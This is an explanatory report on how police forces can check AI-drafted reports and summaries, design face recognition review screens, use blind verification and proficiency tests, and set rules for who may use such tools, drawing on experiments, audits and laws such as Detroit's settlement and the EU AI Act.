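An officer may have to testify about an incident a year later, and a draft report containing errors can alter the officer's memory in the meantime. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report, and those whose report contained errors remembered the incident less accurately. Two precautions largely prevented this: telling people to look actively for errors, and showing them the body-camera footage.

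The participants had read about the incident, and an officer who was there may remember it better. But Adams argues on the RTI podcast that officers remember a report better when they have written it themselves. He suggests that they first make notes or dictate an account, then let the model turn that into prose, and then edit every sentence. The notes or dictation also record what the officer remembered before reading the draft.

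### Keeping the draft and disclosing it

Supervisors cannot recognise an AI draft, so prosecutors and defence lawyers will know that AI drafted a report only if somebody tells them. Draft One prompts officers to sign a statement that they used it and have reviewed the report. But according to EFF, the draft disappears when the officer closes the window, so nobody can later compare it with the final report.

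Fluent Nonsense's *the paperwork revolution* notes that California's SB 524 now requires a disclosure label on every page of an AI-generated police report. According to *California Lawmakers*, the bill also requires agencies to keep the first draft and officers to sign to confirm that they have read the report and that its facts are correct. Utah passed its own disclosure law in 2025. Keeping the draft is the most useful of these rules because a label doesn't show which sentences, if any, the officer changed. Some US prosecutors ask police to tell them when AI helped with a report, and others won't take a case to court if it did.

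England and Wales have no agreed rule on which drafts to keep. Hertfordshire found that it had to disclose every version of the transcripts and statements produced with ADA, which added to the workload of police and prosecutors. Calder and colleagues explain that an invented sentence remains in the earlier draft even if an officer deletes it, so the defence can suggest that the witness changed their story. If a model polishes two officers' statements until they are nearly identical, a barrister can also suggest that the officers colluded.

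### Novices and trained investigators

Few experiments have given trained investigators and novices the same case material and a language model. In an experiment with 92 supervisors, long experience did not help them recognise AI writing, but the experiment had no novice group.

A police force could run a small test of whether experience or access to the source matters more when people check an AI summary. It could plant ten errors in an AI summary of a recorded interview and give the summary to experienced detectives and new recruits, with half of each group also getting the recording. The force would then count the errors each person finds and the correct statements they wrongly change. Experience should help people see which omissions matter, since a detective knows what the prosecution has to prove, but even an experienced detective cannot know what an omitted answer was without hearing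 the recording.

### Checking a summary against the source

The operator can work through an AI summary, statement or search result in this order:

1. Write down what they already know from their own notes before reading the model's text.
2. Mark every factual claim, including names, dates, numbers, quotations and who did what to whom, and find each one in the original. A citation supplied by the model is only a pointer to the passage. For a claim from the internet, that means finding the original record, such as a club's list of matches.
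3. Remove any claim without a source, however plausible.
4. Read a random sample of the material that the summary left out, and all the material from the most important times and people.
5. Ask someone who speaks the language to check the passages of a translation that the case depends on.
6. Save the question put to the model, the name and version of the tool, the files it received, its first draft and the final text.

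In a hypothetical example, a detective gives a model 2,000 messages and gets a summary that makes 40 factual claims. Checking every claim takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. If one claim is false and the detective checks only ten at random, the chance of finding it is one in four, so it is worth checking all 40.

The other 1,940 messages are too many to check in the same way, so the detective reads a random sample. The table shows the chance that the sample includes at least one relevant message that the summary left out.

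| Relevant messages left out | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 23% | 57% |
| 20 | 65% | 97% |

A sample of 300 messages will probably reveal a summary that leaves out a lot, but it will usually miss a single crucial message. The detective should therefore also read every message sent around the time of the offence. If there are 200 of those and each message takes ten seconds, the whole check takes about two and three quarter hours, compared with about five and a half to read everything. Checking a summary of a ten-page interview would save no time, so the detective should read the interview itself.

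## Designing the screen and the review procedure

A detective who writes down what they know before reading an AI summary has a record that the summary can't influence. Many face search systems, by contrast, show the operator a ranked list, a similarity score for each candidate and any criminal history on file before the operator has compared any faces. Vendors and police forces can change what the screen shows and when, and researchers have tested several of the options, mostly on untrained volunteers.

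### Scores and ranking

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 untrained people to act as face examiners. Each saw a man's face from a real surveillance camera, read that he had committed an armed robbery, and compared him with three candidates supposedly found by face recognition. The researchers had picked three similar-looking men who were presumably innocent and randomly assigned their faces scores of 98, 90 and 84. The volunteers rated each candidate's likeness to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

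| Score shown | Average likeness rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Volunteers rated a face as looking more like the robber when it had a higher score, but the score did not affect whom they picked. The robber was never among the candidates, so all 110 people who picked somebody were wrong. The order of the candidates may also have affected the ratings, because the candidate scored 98 always came first and the one scored 84 always came last.

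Research on fingerprint examiners, who also review ranked lists from database searches, separates the effects of score and order. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 prints each as part of their normal casework. Moving the matching print up or down the list affected how often examiners missed it or called the comparison inconclusive. Wrong identifications were more common near the top, even when the right print was further down. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a report on the same project, Dror and Wertheim (2011) found that position mattered most when examiners compared prints quickly and that the scores had no effect.

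These were professionals doing their own job, so the evidence that ranking misleads people is stronger than the evidence that scores do. Shuffling the list stops the software's top-ranked face from always getting the most attention. But the order still matters, because a tired operator may overlook the right face if it lands at the bottom. Shuffling therefore suits a list of ten better than a list of fifty. Two people reviewing the same list should each get a different order, so that they don't both neglect the same face.

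Hiding the score until the operator has answered has little downside, because the software has already used it to choose the candidates. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police fingerprint unit that was considering both measures but wanted more research on how they would affect examiners' work.

### Screens that give an answer

Some systems display a verdict as well as a score. At passport gates, for example, software compares a traveller with their passport photograph and shows a supervisor whether the two match. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated this by labelling pairs of faces "same", "different" or "unresolved". They ran three experiments with 30 students each and made a fifth of the labels wrong in the first two.

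In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. When the pictures showed different people, the students were right 69% of the time with a correct label and 61% with a wrong one. In the second, the researchers told the students to check each label carefully, and they were right 70% and 48% of the time. In the third, the students got feedback at the start and saw no wrong labels for the first two thirds of the task, which encouraged them to trust the labels. Wrong labels then reduced their accuracy on different people by 39 percentage points. Wrong labels reduced accuracy in all three experiments, but the sizes of the drops are rough because each student saw only one to three wrongly labelled pairs of different people.

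A verdict also helps when it is right. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people on 40 pairs of faces alone and on another 40 with the answer of a simulated recognition system. Participants were told that the system was right 95% of the time. They scored 82% alone and 91% with help, so they would have done better still by accepting every answer. The earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock had produced the same pattern. In two of them, scores rose from 76% to 85% with a system that was right 98% of the time.

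Participants lost accuracy by overruling the system's correct answers and accepting its wrong ones. Eight corrected both of its mistakes but overturned two of its correct answers, so they scored exactly 95%. Only 15 of the 160 got every pair right. Before using the system, participants predicted on average that they would score 81.5% with its help, so many seem to have expected to overrule it when it was right.

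Telling operators to trust the system more would not solve the problem. Participants who said they trusted it gained more from its help, but they were also more likely to repeat its mistakes. On pairs that the system misjudged, they were right about 78% of the time without its answer and 53% with it. Those who distrusted it were right 78% and 67% of the time. These percentages come from only two pairs per person in each condition. An operator who always agrees with the software also provides no safeguard against its errors.

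A system's advertised accuracy can also influence people's answers. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 people the answers of one algorithm, which was right about 93% of the time. In different parts of the task, they described its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. But when the algorithm was wrong, the odds that people answered correctly were roughly 45% higher with the "70%" description than with "95%", and about 55% higher with no figure than with "95%". When the algorithm was right, leaving the figure out did not significantly reduce people's accuracy. These estimates are uncertain because few of the algorithm's answers were wrong, but they give a force little reason to display a vendor's accuracy claim on the screen.

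Showing a verdict may sometimes be worthwhile. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that software can help people notice impostors when these are rare, but also biases them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that hurry makes that bias worse. An officer responding to a live alert in the street has a verdict and little time, so the alert should prompt the officer to compare the faces rather than read "match confirmed".

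### Criminal records and other case facts

Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers also did a second task, in which the robbery suspect and all three candidates were Black men. The screen showed a fact about each candidate instead of a score, and the researchers again assigned the facts at random. Of the 148 people who did this task, 84 picked a candidate, and again all of them were wrong.

| What the screen showed | Average likeness rating | Share of identifications |
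|---|---|---|
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51% |
| In prison at the time of the robbery | 3.22 | 26% |
| Former member of the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 23% |

In half of the wrong identifications, volunteers chose the man with the criminal record, although the record barely changed how similar he looked. The man who was in prison during the robbery could not have committed it, yet volunteers chose him about as often as the former coastguard. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. That is plausible, because 128 of the 149 volunteers made at least two mistakes when later asked about what they had read.

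The race of the faces could explain why the criminal record changed the volunteers' picks and the score did not. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the record task were Black, while 69% of the volunteers were white. People find faces of another race harder to match, and difficult judgements are more open to bias. The results therefore don't show that a criminal record sways people more than a score does.

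Case information can also influence professionals. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

A record for robbery is relevant to the investigation of a robbery, but it doesn't show whether two pictures are of the same person. If the record influences the operator's choice, the detective receives a face match and a criminal record as two pieces of evidence, even though the record helped to produce the match. The detective can avoid counting the record twice by adding it after the operator has finished.

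The operator needs some facts about the pictures, such as when each was taken, because faces change with age. Names, offences, addresses and other officers' suspicions can be shown later. Facts that rule somebody out, such as being in prison at the time of the crime, should go to the investigator as a separate check, since volunteers who saw such a fact beside a face made little use of it.

### One face at a time or all at once

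Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, so that operators judge each face on its own instead of choosing the best match in the group. The advice comes from research on eyewitnesses. Witnesses who see a lineup one face at a time pick fewer innocent people but also fewer culprits, which suggests they become more cautious.

An experiment based on SARI, a system used by Italian police, found something different. SARI returns 50 candidates with similarity percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested 180 untrained people on a copy of it. Each participant studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50, and could open the two pictures side by side. Half of the lists did not contain the face, and the table shows how often people picked somebody from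 those lists.

| Display | No percentages | With percentages | With percentages and an instruction to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of several faces | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four faces at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One face at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

Averaged across the columns, the grid produced the fewest wrong picks (28%, against 41% and 40%), and Naser and colleagues recommend it. But its advantage over single faces was not quite statistically significant. When the screen showed no percentages, people who saw one face at a time made the fewest wrong picks. The percentages may therefore be the main reason that display did worse on average, but with 20 people in each cell of the table, this pattern could be due to chance.

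Telling people to ignore the percentages didn't help those who saw one face at a time. They opened the side-by-side comparison 47 times on average, compared with 27 without percentages, but did no better. A police force that doesn't want its operators to use a number should remove it from the screen.

The experiment also partly tested memory, whereas a police operator can keep the probe image in view. Until someone repeats it with police operators, a reasonable choice is the Australian Passport Office's method described earlier, in which the operator rates each face separately and then views them all together before deciding. Neither study tested that combination.

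### Lists without the culprit

Stewart and Kukucka recommend reminding operators that the culprit may not be on the list. The reminder is easy to add, but it may not be enough. Their volunteers could answer "none of them", yet 74% picked an innocent man in the first task and 57% in the second. Fysh and Bindemann's students could not ignore a label even when the researchers asked them to. A specific figure, such as "in our solved cases, the culprit was on the list in three searches out of ten", might work better than a general warning, but a force would have to test it. The buttons for "none of these" and "picture too poor to tell" should be as prominent as the one for a match.

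A stronger measure is to add faces of people who cannot be the culprit, as a properly run photo lineup does. A witness who picks one of these fillers has clearly made a mistake. Without them, every face on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so a wrong pick looks the same as a right one. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who died before the crime.

Adding faces of people known to be innocent also lets a force estimate its error rate. Suppose an operator reviews 700 lists that don't contain the culprit, each with ten candidates from the search and two added faces. If the operator wrongly picks somebody from 280 of the lists, and all 12 faces are equally likely to be picked, about 47 of the picks will be added faces. The force can count those 47 without knowing who committed any of the crimes, and multiply by six to estimate the total number of wrong picks.

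The estimate is too low if the added faces look less like the culprit than the real candidates do, so the force should choose them with the same software. AI can also generate faces that belong to nobody. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* (2026) tested generated faces in photo lineups. Participants identified the suspect in about 70% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the generated faces made the task neither too easy nor too hard. Whoever manages the system has to know which faces are artificial or belong to the dead, so that detectives never receive one as a lead.

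### Judging first and unmasking later

Forensic scientists have a general method for keeping information from influencing a judgement too early, called linear sequential unmasking. The reviewer gets information in a fixed order, starting with the unknown item alone, and documents any change of mind after each step. In a face search it could work like this:

1. The operator sees only the probe image, decides whether it is good enough to use, and notes the features that are clear.
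2. The screen shows a short, shuffled list with the date of each photograph but no names, scores or records.
3. The operator records a judgement of each face and an overall answer, which may be "none of these".
4. The system reveals the scores and the original ranking. The operator may change the answer, but has to give a reason, and the first answer stays in the log.
5. The investigator receives the name and the case facts and looks for independent evidence.

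The first step matters because a clear picture can change what people think they see in a poor one. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that fingerprint examiners were more inclined to judge a mark good enough to compare when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone, even if the mark was highly unsuitable. An operator who has seen a sharp custody photograph may similarly think they see its eyebrows or jaw in a blurred still.

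The log of changed answers makes bias visible but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an operator rejects a face, learns that its score was the highest on the list, and then accepts it. A supervisor who sees only the final answer would assume that the operator and the software had agreed independently. With the log, the supervisor can see that the operator changed the answer after learning the score, and can ask someone else to look.

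The method is easiest to follow where a separate unit runs searches for detectives. A detective who runs a search on their own case already knows the suspects, but could send the probe image and the list, without the names, to a colleague on another case. This would take the colleague a few minutes, which is little time when the result could lead to an arrest.

### The second reviewer

Many police procedures, and some laws, require a second person to confirm a match. This check adds more when the second person does not know the first person's conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher status, as a sergeant would when a constable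 checks their match.

Skill doesn't seem to protect reviewers from this influence. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short clips resembling CCTV footage, each followed by a face to compare with it. With some clips, people also read a statement, supposedly from a super-recogniser, that the face did or didn't match. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when the statement correctly confirmed a match. Those with better face memory were influenced just as much, though only one volunteer scored at a super-recogniser's level.

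Blind verification removes this influence, because the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's answer. But two blind reviewers can still make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20% of look-alikes. If their errors are independent, both accept a given look-alike in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of cases. But some look-alikes are closer than others and tend to fool both reviewers. If each reviewer's error rate is p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

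A correlation of 0.5 would arise, for example, if one look-alike in three fooled 60% of reviewers and the others fooled nobody. The table shows the results of different rules for accepting a match in this example, assuming that each reviewer also rejects 20% of true matches and that these mistakes follow the same pattern.

| Who has to accept the match | Look-alikes accepted per 100, independent errors | Look-alikes accepted per 100, correlated errors | True matches accepted per 100, independent errors | True matches accepted per 100, correlated errors |
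|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Both of two | 4 | 12 | 64 | 72 |
| All of three | 1 | 7 | 51 | 69 |
| At least two of three | 10 | 22 | 90 | 78 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree puts fewer innocent people under suspicion but loses some true matches. When reviewers' errors are correlated, a majority vote does slightly worse than a single reviewer, although it seems to reduce both kinds of error. This is because a face that fools 60% of people will usually fool at least two out of three reviewers. A force deciding whether to arrest somebody should therefore require unanimity. If it is just deciding whether to check an alibi, it might follow up a candidate whom only one reviewer accepted.

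Nobody knows the true correlation for police face searches, and it probably varies with the software and the database. For trained fingerprint examiners, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) estimates that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of wrong exclusions and repeat the other 19%. Wrong exclusions are missed matches, so these figures may not apply to false matches between similar faces. A force could measure its own correlation by giving two operators the same test lists and counting how often they pick the same wrong person.

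Letting reviewers discuss a case may also help. Research that Curley and colleagues summarise found that people matched faces better in pairs than alone, partly because the weaker partner adopted the stronger one's answer. Reviewers can get the benefits of both independent judgement and discussion if they answer separately first and then confer.

Houston's forensic laboratory uses blind verification in its firearms section. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that from November 2015, managers chose about one case a month and hid the first examiner's conclusions from the second. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of the first 40 checks. They settled all eight by discussion, without the third examiner whom the laboratory's rules provide for. A supervisor should still review such cases,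 because one examiner may have given way without being persuaded. One check a month is enough to monitor a unit but doesn't protect the suspects in the other cases, so a force should use blind verification for every match that could lead to an arrest.

Running a second face recognition program is a weak check because two programs can make the same mistake. Edakoth and colleagues tested 12 false matches in their strictest band, three from each of four algorithms. Three pairs of faces came up for two algorithms each, so half of the 12 were shared mistakes. Carragher and colleagues note from their earlier work that people and software also tend to fail on the same pairs. A reviewer who agrees with two programs may therefore be repeating their mistake.

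## Deciding who may use a tool and when

A well-designed screen and a blind second reviewer help little if the operators are bad at the task or the picture is too poor to analyse. Police managers deal with this through gating, which means setting conditions that a tool, an operator or a result must meet before the tool or result may be used. The first condition applies to the tool, and managers should settle it before buying.

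### Testing the tool with its future operators

Vendors and laboratories usually test a tool without the officers who will run it. The Forensic Science Regulator partly addresses this by requiring an organisation to check a rapid DNA machine where staff will use it. If staff want to test a type of sample that the manufacturer's studies left out, the organisation must also validate that use itself.

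Forces could apply the same idea to other tools. A force considering a drug scanner could fill numbered bags with drugs and legal powders and have ten patrol officers and two chemists scan all of them with the same device. If the chemists get a false positive on 2% of the legal powders and the officers on 8%, most of the officers' errors come from how they handle or read the scanner. If both groups get 8%, the device is at fault, and training the officers would waste money. The officers should work as they would on patrol, in the dark and through plastic, because a test in a bright room would understate their errors.

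### How long a proficiency test has to be

The next condition is a proficiency test for each operator, using tasks to which the examiner knows the answers. In a face search test, the most important tasks are candidate lists that don't include the culprit, because any pick from them is wrong.

Suppose an operator wrongly picks somebody from a proportion p of such lists. The chance of a clean score, meaning no wrong picks, on n lists is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an operator who errs on 5% of lists, the chance of a clean score on 60 lists is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A clean score on 60 lists is therefore good evidence that the operator's error rate is below about 5%. It is weak evidence that the rate is much lower, because an operator who errs on 2% of lists would still get a clean score about 30% of the time.

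The table shows the lowest error rate that can be ruled out when an operator makes no errors on the test. By the usual standard, a rate is ruled out if an operator with that rate would have had no more than a 5% chance of making no errors. The testing time assumes three minutes per list.

| Lists without the culprit, none answered wrongly | Rules out error rates above | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
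| 20 | 14% | 1 hour |
| 40 | 7% | 2 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 3 hours |
| 150 | 2% | 7.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |

Dividing three by the number of lists gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible error rate when there are no wrong picks. A single wrong pick in 60 lists weakens the result considerably, ruling out only error rates above about 8%.

### What a training day can measure

A realistic training day has about six working hours. If two go on the law, the software and the force's rules, four remain for testing, which is enough for 80 lists of faces. Balsdon and colleagues also used 80 lists, with the right face missing from half. An operator who makes no mistakes on the 40 lists without the right face has shown an error rate below about 7% on lists of that kind.

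Professional examiners average about 30% errors on simulated searches, so a force that required a perfect score would have almost no operators. A day's test is better at separating weak operators from good ones. In the invented example, Operator A picked somebody from 40% of the lists without the culprit, and Operator B from 15%. If the force passes anyone with ten or fewer wrong picks on 40 such lists, A has a 3.5% chance of passing and B a 3% chance of failing.

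The test can't reliably classify operators whose error rates fall in between. An operator with a 25% error rate would pass 58% of the time. The force could keep testing these operators with the hidden test lists suggested earlier. Six lists a week without the culprit would give about 300 a year, although an operator who recognises a test list may take more care over it.

The test also has to match the job, so it should use candidate lists rather than a standard face test. In Balsdon and colleagues' experiment, the standard tests were too easy to distinguish between the best performers. The researchers made two versions of their list test, with different faces but matched for difficulty. A force also needs at least two versions, so that an operator who fails does not see the same faces on the retake. The pictures should be as poor in quality as those in casework.

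Attending a course doesn't meet this condition, since short courses have shown little or no effect on accuracy. Courses can still teach people which searches the rules allow and what a result can't prove.

### Training rules in US federal agencies

Many agencies have not even required a course. US federal agencies ran 60,000 searches with no training requirement in force, out of roughly 63,000 that the GAO counted for October 2019 to March 2022 in its original 2023 report. Some staff could have taken optional courses, so the auditors didn't establish that untrained people ran all 60,000, although some accounts treat the figure that way. At the FBI, where the records are clearer, only about 5% of the staff who had used one service had completed the training.

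The total of 63,000 searches is also too low, because Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could not say how many searches its staff had run and the FBI could not fully count its own. Headquarters officials at the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and the ATF, which investigates firearms and arson, did not know that staff were using free trial accounts with Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. The three agencies ran about 7,700 searches before they stopped using the service.

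A written requirement did not by itself stop untrained staff from using the tool. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the criminal investigation branch of the immigration agency ICE, began requiring training in March 2021. Over the following year, 15 of the 106 staff who used Clearview AI searched before finishing the training, and they ran 569 of the 2,689 searches (21%). Officials told the auditors that they knew of no such cases. The FBI's AI ethics council approved one unit's use of Clearview AI partly because documents wrongly described training as mandatory.

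Training content varied too. HSI's two courses took about four and a half hours. The US Marshals Service used the vendor's session of about four hours, with a yearly refresher. The FBI recommended a 24-hour course in comparing faces, about as long as the three-day British course that did not improve accuracy on casework pictures.

The Marshals Service also asked Clearview AI to suspend accounts that staff no longer needed, which cut the number from 103 to three. Anyone else who wants a search now sends the picture to one of those three people, all of whom have completed the training. It's much easier to test three operators properly than 103, and they get more practice.

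Seven of the GAO's ten recommendations are now in place. According to the GAO's updates, the FBI has required since December 2023 that training follow the guidance of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group. HSI has given Clearview AI accounts only to trained staff since June 2024, and it reviews the accounts every year. CBP's field operations office requires anyone who plans to use face recognition to take an online course. The three open recommendations concern privacy rules. None of the changes described in the updates includes a published measure of how often operators pick the wrong face.

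### Limits by offence and image quality

A manager then has to decide which cases justify a search. Detroit's rules, among the strictest in the US, stem from the arrest of Robert Williams. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the other terms, which the court can enforce for four years.

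Under the police directive attached to the order, detectives may request a search only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, and only with reasonable suspicion that it will produce relevant information. They may not use live video or mobile devices. Requests go to the Crime Intelligence Unit, which must refuse if:

- the detective does not identify themselves properly or confirm that they have completed the training
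- the crime is not on the list
- there is no reasonable suspicion that the person in the picture had a role in it
- the picture is too poor.

Allowing face searches only for serious crimes puts fewer innocent people at risk but does not make any single search more accurate. It also reserves the tool for cases in which a wrong arrest does the most damage, since people accused of violence are more likely to stay in custody. Requiring a minimum image quality reduces errors directly, because operators can't properly check a match when the face is unclear.

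Detroit lets the examiner judge whether an image is good enough to search. A force could add a minimum, such as 30 pixels between the pupils, but it should base the figure on what its own operators can compare, since software can process far worse pictures than people can. The examiner has to describe the image's quality on a form before searching, so a supervisor can later check whether the unit searched pictures it had called poor, as Michigan staff did in the Williams case.

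### Approval before an arrest

In Detroit, a second examiner and a supervisor must both sign a lead before it goes to the detective. The lead report must show the original picture and any edited version. It must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database and when each was taken. In the Williams case, this would have revealed that the search had not returned a newer licence photograph. The report must also warn that any result will be false if the suspect has no photograph in the database.

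These signatures concern only the likeness, and separate rules cover what the detective does next. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), officers need independent evidence before putting a candidate in a lineup, as in Indiana, and may not use the photograph that the search returned. They also can't seek a warrant based only on a face search and a lineup. Two supervisors must approve the warrant request, and the detective must document the other evidence.

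The second set of rules matters more, as Detroit's history shows. The city's first face recognition policy, which BridgeDetroit dates to 2019, limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required an analyst and a supervisor to verify matches, and banned arrests based solely on a match. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that its policy after the Williams arrest included three independent sign-offs. Yet officers arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. Because a match and a witness's choice from a lineup looked like two pieces of evidence, the arrest did not break the rule against relying on a match alone.

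Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group that supports police use of AI but wants stronger safeguards, describes a similar mistake by Orlando police in the case of Beau Burgess. Officers searched with a picture of a man accused of fraud and theft at a hotel, and the system returned a decades-old mugshot of Burgess. A hotel employee then picked him from a lineup. Burgess had a timecard showing that he was at work 70 miles away. Orlando's policy told officers to make their own determination of identity but did not define what counted as one. Two Florida bills would have required independent evidence before such a lineup, but neither received a hearing in 2026.

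Approval can also become a formality or be skipped. New York City's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that the NYPD largely complies with the city's law on surveillance technology but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face searches, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. *Biometrics* (2026), an article by the vendor CaraComp, says about a third of searches by the NYPD's Intelligence Division lacked the supervisor's review required by policy. Its figure of 8,700 such searches is less reliable, because that is also about a third of the 26,000 searches it attributes to a different unit.

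A rule that covers only one unit may also let officers get a search done elsewhere. Under NYPD policy, a search outside the department's own photographs needs approval from a very senior officer. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which defends New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, complained that in one case the face recognition unit found no match and another part of the department then supplied one, which led to a wrongful arrest. Conditions should therefore apply to every search made for the force, including those it asks someone else to run. Detroit applies its conditions to requests from outside agencies, which must have a formal agreement and keep to the same list of crimes.

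### What happened to Detroit's searches

Detroit police made 115 requests in 2020. They ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2023 figure is inferred from the 91% fall between 2023 and 2025. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules it introduced in August 2024. Annual totals don't show how much of the 2024 fall came before August, and the Woodruff case may already have made detectives more cautious.

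In 2020, 60% of requests led to a possible match, compared with one of nine in 2025. If the true rate were still 60%, the chance of one or none in nine would be about 0.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The success rate should have risen if the rules had mainly removed hopeless requests. The department may now require more before it calls something a lead, or detectives may save the tool for cases in which everything else has failed. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, has called the tool a "last resort".

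Nobody has shown how the change affected the number of crimes solved. The department has no figures, from before or after it, on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches from 2017 to August 2023. The department says it has finished the audit, but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. An ACLU lawyer welcomed the fall in searches and said the right number was zero. Neither he nor the department can say whether the searches no longer being run would have caught violent offenders or implicated more innocent people.

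The department could still find part of the answer by following up the requests its examiners refused and recording how many of those crimes it later solved by other means. For the solved ones, an outside examiner could run the refused picture and see whether the culprit or somebody else came first in the results.

### Withdrawing access

A force also needs a rule for taking the tool away from an operator. Las Vegas makes officers who use drug kits retake the course after two false positives in a year. This rule is simple, but a fixed number of mistakes is unfair to busy operators. If 5% of each operator's picks are wrong on average, one who makes 20 picks a year has a 26% chance of at least two wrong ones, while one who makes 100 has a 96% chance.

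An operator who makes two confirmed errors should take a new proficiency test, and the result should decide whether they keep access. Managers should suspend access at once if an operator hides a result or searches without a valid case. Detroit's directive treats any violation of the policy as major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal. This deters misuse, but applying it to honest mistakes would give operators a reason to hide them.

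Access to a tool should also expire when people stop using it, because officers can forget how to work it within months, as some did with phone triage software. HSI's annual account review would catch such cases only if it checked recent use and skill as well as course records.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces, at least two people with that competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider the two-person rule disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it. The Act also bars police from relying solely on the output of a search of recorded images to make a decision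 that harms someone's legal position.

The Act does not specify a level of competence, so a member state could accept a short course. The word "separately" suggests independent judgements, but the Act does not expressly stop the second person from knowing the first one's answer. The Act does not cover tools without AI, such as colour tests. Police do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as police face search and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

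In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code applies to a defined set of forensic science activities, whoever performs them. A constable who runs a rapid DNA machine to produce evidence therefore has to work within an accredited organisation's system. The regulator's guidance lists the skills needed, including sampling, spotting faults and knowing whom to tell. It lets an organisation divide these skills between several people, so an officer can load a swab without learning to interpret a profile.

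The code does not bind an officer whose task falls outside its definitions. A manager should check those definitions for each tool, because an operator is no more accurate when the result is called "intelligence". The code also does not apply in Scotland, so it does not cover Police Scotland's phone kiosks.

At least 15 US states restrict or regulate police face recognition, according to BridgeDetroit, but their rules differ. Washington's 2020 law and Colorado's 2022 law require agencies to periodically train everyone who operates a face recognition service on what it can and can't do and how to interpret and act on its output. Agencies must also test the service in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. Neither law requires operators to pass a proficiency test. Colorado's separate law on drug kits restricts some arrests after a colour test but lets the police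 decide who performs the test.

### The case against strict conditions

Strict conditions can leave crimes unsolved, and the people harmed by that are harder to identify than those whom police wrongly arrest. The GAO describes two cases in which a face search led investigators to a suspect. In one, a federal task force searched with a suspected abuser's face, taken from child abuse material, and found a similar face on a public social media profile. This lead and other investigative work resulted in an arrest and a 35-year prison sentence. In the other, ATF investigators searched with footage of a man suspected of setting fire to a police vehicle in Philadelphia. A profile in the results included his phone number. Location data obtained with a warrant placed the phone at the scene, and he confessed.

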